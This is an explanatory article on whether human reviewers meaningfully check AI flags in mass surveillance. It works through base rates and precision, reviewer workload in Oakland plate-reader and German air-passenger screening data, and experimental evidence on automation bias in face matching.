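# Human review as a safeguard in AI-assisted mass surveillance

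## What a human reviewer does in a surveillance system, and what is claimed for it

Mass surveillance means gathering information about a great many people, most of whom are not suspected of anything. No agency employs enough people to read everything it gathers, so software checks it first. The software compares faces with a list of wanted people, searches messages for names, or gives every traveller a score. A flag is anything the software singles out for attention, whether a message, a person or a place. Human review is the step where a person confirms or rejects a flag before anyone acts on it. That person is called the reviewer or, in an intelligence agency, the analyst.

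Governments rely on human review when they defend their surveillance systems, and it can change which rules apply to a system. According to Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, the US Department of Homeland Security avoids classifying AI tools as high-risk by arguing that a human reviews their output. She thinks the argument rests on a fallacy.

Outsiders seldom see human review at work. For *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, the campaign group Privacy International had to use leaked documents, procurement requests and public statements to work out how intelligence agencies use AI. An invented system is easier to describe step by step.

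### One system, from collection to audit

Suppose a national railway police force wants to find people who carry illegal guns by train. It collects ticket sales, footage from station cameras, and the location records and text messages of every phone that passes through a station. At this stage, a judge or minister approves the collection and officials choose the sources, but they decide which kinds of data to collect without considering any particular traveller.

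In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case about bulk interception of communications, the British government and the European Court of Human Rights disagreed about when surveillance meaningfully interferes with privacy. The government accepted that it had interfered with the applicants' privacy, but submitted that the only meaningful interference could have come when someone selected communications for examination. This would mean that meaningful surveillance begins with the human reviewer. The Court instead saw a process in which the intrusion deepens at each stage: interception and first storage, the application of search terms (called "selectors"), examination by analysts, and storage and use of the results. On this view, a good deal of intrusion has already happened before a reviewer examines anything, and review cannot undo it.

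Next, the railway software discards most of the incoming data and gives each traveller a score from 0 to 100. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) describes this kind of work as filtering, flagging and triage, meant to put the most relevant items in front of an analyst. People shape this stage too. Engineers chose which facts raise a score, and someone set the threshold for flagging a traveller, say at 90. A lower threshold would catch more gun couriers but would typically flag more innocent travellers as well. Whoever sets it works from totals and test results and never meets the travellers it affects.

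The system flags every traveller who scores above 90, just as the gate at a shop door beeps at a customer. The shop gate can be used to explain three numbers that people often confuse. Suppose 1,000 customers leave the shop in a day and five of them have stolen something.

- The base rate is the share of the watched population that really is what the system looks for. Here it is 5 in 1,000.
- The false flag rate is the share of innocent people whom the system flags. If the gate beeps at 20 of the 995 honest customers, because a cashier forgot to take off a tag, the rate is about 2 per cent.
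- Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If the gate also catches four of the five thieves, it has beeped 24 times and been right four times, so its precision is one in six.

Even if a shop's security gate goes off for only 2 per cent of honest customers, five out of six people the guard stops can still be honest.

At the railway police, a reviewer opens a flag. Her screen shows a name, a score of 93, a photograph, a map of recent journeys and four text messages that the software picked out. She can confirm or reject the flag. Nothing happens to the traveller until she decides, so she is *in the loop*, meaning she takes part in the individual decision. A supervisor who watched a live list of automatic stops and could halt them would be *on the loop*.

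The reviewer works with limited information. She sees the four messages that pushed the score up and perhaps none of the four hundred about football and dinner. She may have no way to learn that the phone changed hands last month. She also sees nobody who scored below 90, so she can clear people who were wrongly flagged but cannot find a courier who scored 40, however careful she is.

A reviewer may also defer too readily to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it, as when a driver follows the satnav despite a road sign pointing the other way. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came, like a driver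 who misses a turn because the satnav was silent. Surveillance is prone to errors of omission on a large scale, because the reviewer sees no flag both when there is no problem and when the system has missed one.

If she confirms the flag, two officers meet the train and search the man in the photograph. Unlike her, they can see him in person, but they may know only that a colleague confirmed the match, and may think it rested more on human judgment than it did. The search at least shows whether she was right, whereas if she rejects the flag, nobody searches him and nobody finds out.

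Months later, an inspector opens the audit log, which records who searched, saw, confirmed or rejected what, and why. The inspector can use it to spot a reviewer who confirms every flag within five seconds, or one who looked up a former girlfriend. The log has no record of the couriers the software missed, because nobody opened a file on them. To estimate how many there were, somebody would have to pick unflagged travellers at random and examine them, which means going through the private lives of people who are not suspected of anything. That intrusion may be one reason to check for missed cases with test data or volunteers instead.

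### Three jobs under one name

The statement "a human reviews every flag" can mean quite different things. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons why lawmakers might want a person involved in an automated decision, including preserving jobs and proving that something has been done. They add that policymakers rarely say which they have in mind. In surveillance, the three most important purposes are catching errors, limiting how many people are examined, and answering for the decision.

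Most people picture the reviewer catching errors. Crootof and colleagues distinguish three kinds: factual errors, results that are right on paper but wrong in context, and bias. The railway reviewer would correct a factual error if she noticed that the phone had a new owner. She would correct for context if she knew that the man with a rifle in his luggage was on his way to a biathlon. Bias is harder to correct. If the software scores one district's residents higher because police have always searched more people there, each flag may look reasonable by itself. The pattern only shows across thousands of flags, so a reviewer who handles them one at a time would struggle to see it.

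Human review limits how many people can be examined. Thirty reviewers who each get through 40 flags a day can examine at most 1,200 people a day. This capacity limit holds however skilled or attentive the reviewers are, as long as nobody may act without them. Crootof and colleagues call this a friction role, in which the benefit comes from human slowness, and they note that privacy scholars have long traced some of the harms of surveillance to its growing efficiency. But the limit applies only to what people look at, and the software has already gone through everyone's messages. Mondaq's *From Battlefields To Beat Cops*, a legal commentary, points out that a capable system could profile millions without any analyst deciding to investigate a particular person.

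Answering for a decision means being able to give reasons to the person it affects and taking the blame if those reasons were bad. Crootof and colleagues think it may be fair to hold a reviewer responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these, she becomes what other scholars call a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for results she could not change. A related term, "moral crumple zone", comes from the part of a car that gives way in a crash, and describes a reviewer who takes the blame while the system and its makers are protected. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

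A reviewer can do one of these jobs without doing the others, and sometimes improving one makes another worse. A reviewer who confirms everything in ten seconds catches no errors, but her name is still on every decision. A clearer screen may help her catch more mistakes per hour, but it will also let her review more people per hour, which weakens the limit her time places on how many people the system can process.

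### The positions

Agencies and many legislators hold that a person supplies context and accountability, which software lacks. The view is reasonable, since people are better at judging circumstances while software is better at weighing many factors and treating like cases alike, so a combination should have the merits of both. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argues in about:intel's *Will AI solve the "information overload" challenge for intelligence agencies?* that AI can add to human creativity and judgment, provided that oversight is effective and the agency deals with risks such as bias. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and similar documents on human oversight of government algorithms of all kinds. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for human involvement that is "meaningful".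 In the United States, Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds the same safeguard in policies ranging from the White House's framework to new state legislation, and says it is fast becoming the default answer.

Green reads the research as showing that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they give a false sense of security that makes it easier to adopt a faulty tool, and they let vendors and agencies shift the blame to junior staff. He thinks an agency should have to justify in writing that an algorithm is suitable, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. He does not conclude that the software should run alone.

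Others share the worry but don't go as far. *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece in FedScoop, objects that a reviewer can satisfy the rule while lacking the information, time or backing to challenge the system. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor advises that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself and build its safeguards accordingly. Crootof and colleagues would regulate the whole arrangement of people, screens, training and workload, and stop treating the addition of a person as a remedy.

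Hardly anyone defends a reviewer's mere presence as a safeguard, at least in writing. People still disagree about whether a reviewer with enough time, training and authority would do much better, and settling that depends more on experiments and field records than on arguments from principle.

Some people in the military and in industry make a separate argument, that human analysts cause serious delays. In 2017 the director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite pictures, estimated that the agency would need 8 million analysts to go through its next 20 years of imagery by hand. Blanchard and Taddeo, who quote the remark, treat this as a capacity problem that AI can ease by freeing analysts for harder work. Their proposal is milder than removing analysts altogether, but it also starts from the complaint that human review is too slow.

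Some civil-liberties writers see this shortage of human labour as a safeguard. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (Schneier on Security, 2023) that the need for human labour has always limited spying. The American digital-rights group EFF warns that AI amplifies mass surveillance by cutting the time and labour it takes. *AI and the Golden Age of Surveillance* (Security Boulevard, 2025) goes furthest, calling slow clerks a natural bottleneck that served as "a de facto Bill of Rights".

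"Bottleneck" is usually a criticism, but in this debate it can also be praise for a reviewer who slows the system down. Both sides are describing the same person checking the same flags, so a reader has to work out which sense is meant. Crootof and colleagues hold both views. They count slowness among a reviewer's possible uses, but they also warn that it can block the speed that was the software's whole advantage. An agency can reasonably want either a quick review or one that slows the system down, but it shouldn't claim credit for both.

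### What to ask about a system

The order of these questions matters because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless. For example, good training will not help a reviewer who has four seconds to assess each flag.

1. Which job is the review supposed to do, and at which stage does the reviewer stand? Can anyone act on a flag without her?
2. How many flags arrive each day, what share of them is correct, and how long does a reviewer have for each?
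3. Do reviewers notice when a flag is wrong? Does anyone look for what the software missed?
4. Is a reviewer free to reject a flag? The EDPS gives four conditions for effective oversight, which it takes from earlier research: a means to intervene, the relevant information, real power to override, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer who expects trouble for every rejection fails on the power to override, even if the button works.
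5. What else can reviewers look up while they are logged in, and who reads the audit log?
6. What does the law require of the review, and who answers to a person whom the system flagged wrongly?
7. Has anyone outside the agency tested the step, and who has the power to switch the system off if it fails?

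## How many flags there are, and how long a reviewer has for each

Even very good software can send reviewers far more wrong flags than correct ones. A system might watch 10 million people to find 100 of them, flag 99 of the 100, and wrongly flag only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. But 0.1 per cent of the other 9,999,900 people is about 10,000, so reviewers would receive 99 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be just under 1 per cent.

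Most flags are wrong because the base rate is only 1 in 100,000. When the people sought are this rare and the software finds nearly all of them, precision is roughly the base rate divided by the false flag rate. Here that is 1 in 100,000 divided by 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100. For most flags to be correct, the software would have to flag fewer than 99 innocent people out of almost ten million.

### What reviewers can do with 10,000 wrong flags

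Someone now has to examine 10,099 flags. At 20 minutes each, enough to read some messages and find out who owns the phone, that would take about 3,400 hours, or a year's work for two people. At 20 seconds each, it would take 56 hours. Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds reviewing some targets in Gaza.

If the software runs once a year, an agency can easily spend the 20 minutes on each flag. If it produces this many flags every day, the agency needs about 420 reviewers working eight hours a day without a break. With thirty reviewers, the invented railway police could give each flag 86 seconds.

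How much the review achieves depends on how differently the reviewers treat correct and wrong flags:

| What the reviewers reject | Real cases confirmed | Innocent people confirmed | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Half of all flags, at random | about 50 | 5,000 | 1% |
| 10% of correct flags, 90% of wrong ones | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 10% of correct flags, 99% of wrong ones | 89 | 100 | 47% |

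Reviewers who reject 90 per cent of the wrong flags spare 9,000 innocent people a visit from the police, but they also reject ten real cases. Their review does a lot of good for 3,400 hours of work, yet 11 out of 12 people whom the police then visit are innocent. Reviewers who reject 99 per cent of the wrong flags let through a tenth as many innocent people.

The reviewers in the second row, who decide by coin toss, override 50 per cent of flags. This halves the number of visits but leaves precision unchanged, yet an agency could present the override rate as proof of independent judgment. An override rate means little until somebody counts the overrides of correct and wrong flags separately.

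The fact that clears a person may take ten minutes to find, and a reviewer with 20 seconds will not find it, however good her judgment. Only experiments can measure how accurate reviewers are with either amount of time, but the table shows how accurate they would need to be. If they keep 90 per cent of the correct flags, they must reject more than 99.1 per cent of the wrong ones for most of the people they confirm to be real cases.

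An agency with too many flags and too few reviewers can hire more people, shorten each review, leave some flags unread or raise the threshold for flagging. Raising the threshold costs little, but it leaves more real cases unflagged, and reviewers never see those. Suppose it cuts the wrong flags from 10,000 to 1,000 and the correct ones from 99 to 70. The workload falls to about 360 hours and the precision of the flags sent to reviewers rises to 6.5 per cent, but the number of real cases left unflagged rises from one to 30.

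### Oakland switches its alerts off

Police in Oakland, California, left flags unread. They use Flock Safety cameras, whose software reads the plate of each passing car and compares it with "hot lists" of plates that police are looking for. In their annual report for 2025, included in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), the police counted 638.7 million plate reads and 1,099,837 alerts. That is about 3,000 alerts a day, or an average of one every 29 seconds. The police reported 290 cameras, while Flock Safety's page *Oakland CA PD* lists 293.

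Stolen plates accounted for 620,331 of the year's alerts and stolen vehicles for another 33,235, together 59 per cent of the total. The department keeps both kinds switched off because it does not have the staff to respond to them on top of its emergency calls. The police want a setting that would send these alerts only in quiet hours, but Flock has not finished it.

Of the rest, 330,905 came from other police agencies' lists and 111,587 from Oakland's own. The report gives both 92,326 and 3,779 as yearly figures for cars linked to felonies, but only 3,779 fits the total for 2025. That would be about ten a day, and officers do go out and look for those cars.

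There are fewer different cars than alerts, because a car can pass many cameras in a day and, as the Hungarian news site Origo points out, each camera sends its own alert. Flock's page, which lists about 1.45 million vehicles detected in 30 days, gives a rough idea of the repetition. If those are distinct vehicles, the cameras read each one about 36 times a month on average.

People disagree about what the total means. Bryan Culbertson, a critic quoted by Carscoops (2026), calls the system "useless noise" because 3,000 cars were stolen and Flock sent 70 times as many alerts. His ratio fits the second half of 2024, when stolen plates and vehicles set off about 210,000 alerts. But nearly nine in ten of those were for stolen plates, so the number of stolen cars is the wrong comparison. Rahul Sidhu, Flock's chief strategy officer, said that any department with limited resources would struggle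 with the volume. The advocacy site Garry's List argues that the cameras worked and showed that the city could detect more crime than it could deal with.

Both camps are partly right, because repeated alerts can help officers follow a moving car, but an alert that nobody has time to read is useless even when it is correct. Neither camp can work out the share of wrong alerts from Oakland's count, or from the year's 162 arrests and 174 recovered vehicles. Some of those arrests and recoveries came from searches of stored images, officers had to log them by hand, and an alert that is switched off cannot lead to an arrest.

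### How many of the flags are wrong

Police in Roseville, also in California, examined 1,427 stolen-vehicle and felony alerts from 2023 and 2024. They found that Flock's software had misread the plate in 71 per cent of them, according to Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026), which relays reporting by Business Insider. The software flagged one man's car at least six times because it read a 9 as an 8. The alerts continued after he removed a plate cover that officials thought might be the cause.

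Flock replies that its cameras read more than 96 per cent of characters correctly in the best conditions, and that Roseville's conditions were poor. The city used older hardware, mounted it higher and further from traffic than the company advises, and photographed only the rear of each car. We therefore can't infer much about Oakland's error rate from Roseville's.

But Flock's figure and Roseville's can both be true. A standard Californian plate has seven characters, so if errors are independent, software that reads 96 per cent of characters correctly will read about 75 per cent of whole plates correctly. Nearly all the misread plates belong to innocent drivers, and a few of the misreadings match a number on a hot list. Since cars that are on the list are rare, those few false matches can outnumber the correct alerts, just as the 10,000 outnumbered the 99.

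A misread plate is at least easy for a reviewer to catch, because she can compare the reading with the photograph. Roseville requires its officers to verify every alert before they act, and the department says it knows of no wrongful stop or arrest caused by a misreading. If there were none, a quick check was enough to keep about a thousand wrong flags from causing one. But the department's statement is weaker evidence than a search that found none would be.

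That comparison misses other errors. SFist's *Police Pull Oakland Woman Over* (2026) reports that in March 2026 police in Hayward stopped Ann Nomura, a 65-year-old driver from Oakland, and told her to get out with her hands up. Thieves had swapped her plates for a pair linked to a serious crime. The camera had read the plate correctly and the plate belonged on the list, so a count of misreadings would have treated this flag as correct. A list can also be out of date. The office of Los Angeles Council District 13 cites a finding by the police department's inspector general that plate alerts helped recover 337 stolen vehicles, while at least 161 alerts concerned vehicles that turned out not to be stolen. Precision can't be calculated from these figures because the first counts vehicles and the second counts alerts.

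Schools have a smaller version of the problem. In Lawrence, Kansas, the monitoring tool Gaggle flagged over 1,200 incidents in pupils' online activity in ten months, and about two thirds were non-issues, according to the Milwaukee Independent, cited by Wilkins in *AI Surveillance Systems Are Causing a Staggering Number of Wrongful Arrests*. Precision was therefore about one third, far better than in the invented example, probably because worrying messages are much more common among teenagers than wanted criminals are among the general public. There were also only about four flags a day, so one person could spend 20 minutes on each and finish in an hour and a half.

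More time does not help a reviewer who has no choice about what to report. Wilkins writes that Florida and Tennessee require schools to tell the police whenever a pupil hints at violence in any form. In Polk County, Florida, Gaggle flagged about 500 pupils in four years, and at least 72 children were arrested or taken to hospital against their will. The figures do not show how many of the 72 were in danger or dangerous. The Lawrence figures leave out how many messages Gaggle scanned, so nobody can work out the false flag rate, and they cannot include pupils in trouble whose messages the tool did not flag.

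### A check by hand that rejects most flags

The best published example of review at scale is Germany's screening of air passengers. Airlines send passengers' booking data to a unit of the Federal Criminal Police Office, where software compares it with police databases and with "patterns" meant to pick out suspicious journeys. The Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), a government answer to members of parliament, gives the figures for 2025.

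The system processed data on 176.9 million passengers that year, with frequent flyers counted more than once. The databases produced 242,427 cases and the patterns produced 4,615. Staff checked every case, as EU law requires, confirming 100,406 and rejecting the other 59 per cent. The year before, they had confirmed 89,982 of 214,240 cases and rejected 58 per cent, according to the Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025).

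These reviewers probably had minutes rather than seconds for each case. The unit has 100 staff. If each spent 1,600 hours a year only on reviewing cases, they would have about 39 minutes per case. The true figure is lower because the unit also received 7,120 requests to search past bookings. Without the unit's review, border police and customs would have received almost two and a half times as many cases. The government does not explain why staff rejected the other cases, but an obvious possibility is that some travellers shared a name with a wanted person.

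It is harder to tell how many of the confirmed cases were right. In 76,204 of them, the match concerned a wanted object, such as a stolen passport, and the government has not evaluated the outcomes. That leaves about 24,000 that concerned people, if the government counted both kinds in the same way. In 12,819 cases, officers met the passenger and established that he or she was the wanted person. The rest, roughly half, are not necessarily mistakes. The members of parliament who asked for the figures note that some people book a flight and never board it.

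The *BKA* article on the news site heise online calls the success rate low, comparing 1,525 arrests in 2024 with 548 million records. That comparison is too harsh, because one passenger can generate several records and most alerts are for something other than an arrest, such as a check or a discreet report of where someone has travelled. In 2025 there was about one arrest for every 114,000 passengers, close to the base rate in the invented example. German reviewers still confirm two in five flags, compared with one in a hundred in that example, partly because the software mostly looks for people and documents already on a list, and partly because the list contains far more than arrest warrants.

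The patterns are closer to what people fear from mass surveillance, because they can flag a traveller whom no police force is looking for. In October 2025 the unit was running 83 of them. The government publishes how many cases the patterns produce but not how many of those the staff confirm, so the rejection rate for patterns could be much higher than the overall rate.

The figures also do not measure how many wanted people flew unnoticed. By April 2026 the airlines connected to the system carried about 91 per cent of passengers, and the law does not cover private flights. Someone who travels on a false passport that no database lists, and whose journey fits none of the patterns, is never among the cases that staff spend their 39 minutes on.

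## Whether reviewers notice when the machine is wrong

Staff at the German passenger-data unit rejected 59 per cent of their cases in 2025, but that figure combines correct and wrong flags. An ideal reviewer would reject every wrong flag and no correct ones.

Reviewers who override the software equally often can differ greatly in how well they spot its errors. Suppose the northern and southern offices of the railway police each receive 1,000 flags, of which 100 are correct, and each office rejects 82 per cent of them. The northern office rejects 810 wrong flags and 10 correct ones, so it confirms 90 correct flags and 90 flags on innocent people. The southern office rejects flags at random, so it confirms about 18 correct flags and 162 flags on innocent people.

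Overrides can make decisions worse. In many American courts, software advises judges on whether to release a defendant before trial. Green cites evidence that judges often detain people the software advised releasing, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. He thinks judges' overrides typically do harm.

Counting how often reviewers override wrong flags, and how often they override correct ones, requires knowing which flags are wrong. Experimenters often plant the errors, but results can still depend on which answers they treat as correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people classified medical images with and without help from AI. When the researchers scored them against the images' original labels, AI help raised their accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 per cent. Against an independent standard,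 with the ambiguous images left out, accuracy rose from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent, about half the gain. A police force could similarly misjudge its reviewers if it graded them by whether a prosecution followed.

### Errors that fool both the software and the reviewer

A wrong flag gets through only if the software raises it and the reviewer then confirms it. So the share of innocent people who are wrongly confirmed is:

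false flag rate × share of wrong flags that reviewers confirm

In the earlier example of a system that watches ten million people, 0.1 per cent times 10 per cent is 0.01 per cent, or about 1,000 innocent people.

Multiplying the software's false flag rate by the reviewers' error rate only works if the reviewers' error rate was measured on flags the software produced. Face-recognition software sends reviewers the people who look most like the wanted person, and these are harder to rule out than random strangers. Suppose the software scans ten million people and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000. If reviewers accept 30 per cent of those flags, they will wrongly confirm about 3,000 innocent people as matches. An error rate of 1 in 100, measured on random pairs of strangers, would give an estimate of only about 100. The larger the database, the better the look-alikes are likely to be.

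People find it hard to compare strangers' faces even without this problem. In laboratory tests with good, evenly lit photographs, they get up to 20 per cent of pairs wrong, according to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on faces that software had picked. Australia's passport office uses such software to catch people who apply for a second passport under a false name. For each applicant's photograph, the software searched more than a million passport pictures and returned the eight most similar. In half of these lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older picture of the applicant. Thirty-six students each went through 300 lists and had to pick out the applicant or say the applicant was absent. They had no time limit for each list and took about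 ten seconds on average.

The students were right on 45.1 per cent of the lists for adults and 39.0 per cent of those for children. Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50 per cent but would never have caught a fraud. In an older test, where people looked for a man in a line-up of ten and the photographs were taken only minutes apart, they were right about 70 per cent of the time. The look-alikes probably explain part of the difference. Ageing probably explains some of it too, since the two pictures of each adult were taken almost ten years apart on average.

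Poor images can make the problem worse. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that the software's answer swayed people more when the faces were masked. Masks also make recognition harder for software, so reviewers may rely on it more when it is less reliable.

### Giving way to a wrong answer

The passport lists did not indicate which face the students should choose, so their mistakes came mostly from a lack of skill. Automation bias is a different problem, because a reviewer may be able to see the error and still defer to the machine.

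Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants gave their own answer, then saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system and could change theirs. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Its six mistakes were on pairs that a real program had rated close to the borderline.

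The system's help made people more accurate at every speed, especially when they had only two seconds. But on the pairs that the system got wrong, they did worse after seeing its answer than before. The system was also more accurate on its own, at 92.3 per cent, than people were on average with its help, because they rejected more of its correct answers than they corrected wrong ones.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), citing 2024 work by Vaccaro and colleagues, uses "synergy" to mean that a person and a machine together outperform either one alone. The volunteers in the face-matching experiment did better with the system than without it, but they did not reach synergy because they did not outperform the system alone. For a safeguard, the important comparison is with the machine, because the reviewer is there to improve on what the software would have done without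 her.

People can make mistakes when reviewing a machine's answers even if every answer is right. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave volunteers the answers of a system that was right about every pair of faces, but none of the volunteers got a perfect score.

Reviewers may defer to any earlier decision, not just a computer's. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Their ratings shifted when a label showed an earlier decision on the pair, and it made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person. An agency that adds a second reviewer should probably hide the first reviewer's decision from her.

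How easily people spot a mistake also depends on the kind of mistake. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had actually written the answers. Each worker checked ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those had wrong answers.

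The workers caught 82 per cent of the errors with wrong digits and about 77 per cent of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught just 31 per cent of the errors that they could recognise only by applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure. In one table the answer was correct but looked odd to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21 per cent of the workers accepted it.

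Misreading a number plate is similar to getting the digits wrong. Flagging a text message as a threat when it quotes a film is closer to the rule errors, because every word on the screen is accurate but the software misinterpreted the message. If the pattern holds for surveillance, a quick check will remove many clerical errors but leave most errors of interpretation.

### Aircraft, cadets and the public

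Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries a task closer to military intelligence. They had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Then they usually saw advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more likely to follow AI advice. But these figures include changes after good advice, so they don't measure how often people missed an error.

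Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked separately at how people responded to right and wrong AI advice. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains officers, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier aircraft, which showed enough detail for people to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for sex, age, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The paper also reports these switches as 3.9 and 9.0 per cent of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

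Even the higher figures probably understate how readily people gave way, since anyone who had already chosen the wrong answer had no reason to switch. The paper's measure of "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice, has the same problem. The paper reports it in about 45 per cent of trials for both groups, but the advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so the figure seems to include many people who were right from the start and kept their answer.

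The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent right in practice, while the public got 52 per cent, which is close to chance and gave them good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, so skill may not fully explain it. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still in testing, but this made little difference to how often the public switched. The cadets may have learned this in training, or West Point may select people who already respond this way, and Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have separated the two causes.

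### Whether experts do better at their own jobs

Green bases his doubts about human oversight on experiments in many fields. He cites studies in which people discounted accurate advice and relied on inaccurate advice, and others in which an algorithm's errors lowered the quality of experts' judgments. He argues that this is to be expected, since an agency typically adopts software because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes.

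That reasoning fits face matching well, because the reviewer and the software look at the same two pictures, but it fits less well when the reviewer can find out something the software doesn't know. If she learns that a phone changed hands last month, she can reject the flag without being better than the software at prediction. Green himself mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of child abuse and neglect, and an evaluation found that staff overrode many of its errors. He calls it an open question how far better methods could improve human oversight.

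The strongest evidence on the other side suggests that automation bias depends on who is tested and on what task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Of the studies that found it, five used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave experts work unlike their own. Three tested experts on their real tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on work that suited them.

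The sample is small and its count is inconsistent, since the list of nine studies names one twice and the breakdown adds up to ten. But the pattern is plausible. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, while professionals have reasons to care about the answer and can often judge the raw data without the machine's advice. Many of the alarming percentages may therefore describe online workers better than trained analysts.

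Daily practice and years of experience do not always make reviewers more accurate. In their second experiment, White and colleagues tested 24 passport officers who checked candidate lists as part of their daily work and had been in the job for eight years on average. The officers did no better than untrained people, even with real passport photographs selected by the software they used at work. Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent much of their day comparing faces in detail, scored 20 percentage points higher. If the untrained group was as accurate as the students in the first experiment, the specialists were still wrong about a third of the time.

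This doesn't directly contradict the survey, because the candidate lists tested skill and the survey was about deference. An expert may rely on her own judgment instead of the machine's and still pick the wrong face. Experience may have helped so little because passport staff seldom learn which faces they got wrong, whereas a doctor often finds out how a patient fared. Intelligence analysts may be more like the passport staff, since nobody follows up most of the flags they reject.

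Real reviewers also see a different mix of right and wrong answers than laboratory volunteers do. In the experiments with aircraft and emissions tables, roughly half of the machine's answers were wrong, while a surveillance system can produce 99 wrong flags for every correct one. A reviewer who has rejected hundreds of flags in a row will probably expect the next one to be wrong. She may therefore confirm fewer flags on innocent people than a volunteer would, but also reject more of the rare correct ones. White and colleagues acknowledge that real matches very rarely appear on candidate lists, and say they put one on half of their lists because they had limited time for testing.

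Beck and colleagues looked for this kind of adjustment. Some of their workers saw three wrong answers at the start and others saw three correct ones, but this made no difference to how they handled the remaining seven. However, three tables are very little compared with months on the job. An agency could test how its own staff behave by slipping flags it knows to be wrong or correct into their normal work.

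The experiments are also better evidence about hurried checks than careful ones. Volunteers spent between two seconds and about a minute on each item and could use only what was on the screen. Analysts with half an hour and access to other records might do much better if they used the time to look for evidence against the flag.

### What helps, and by how much

In the studies that Green cites, explaining an algorithm's advice did not help people make better use of it. It sometimes made them trust wrong advice more, in one case even when the explanations had no connection with how the algorithm worked. Ziadeh and Knoche add that people who get tired of searching through text or images may look only at what the software has highlighted. The railway reviewer faces this risk with her four selected messages. General information about a system's known weaknesses reduced misplaced trust in some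 of the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche surveyed, but only added to the workload in others.

How a system presents its answer can also affect reviewers' judgment. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, some people saw only the system's verdict on two faces, while others saw its similarity score. The two groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the verdict leaned towards saying "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. A score may therefore help reviewers recognize when they are unsure.

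Green, like Ziadeh and Knoche, cites studies in which people did better if they made up their own minds before seeing the machine's advice. The volunteers in the face-matching and aircraft experiments also decided first, but some still abandoned correct answers when the machine disagreed. This method is also hard to apply to surveillance, because a reviewer who opens a flag already knows that the software suspects the person. An agency could hide this by mixing unflagged people in with the flagged ones, but that would be as intrusive as examining unflagged people to look for missed cases.

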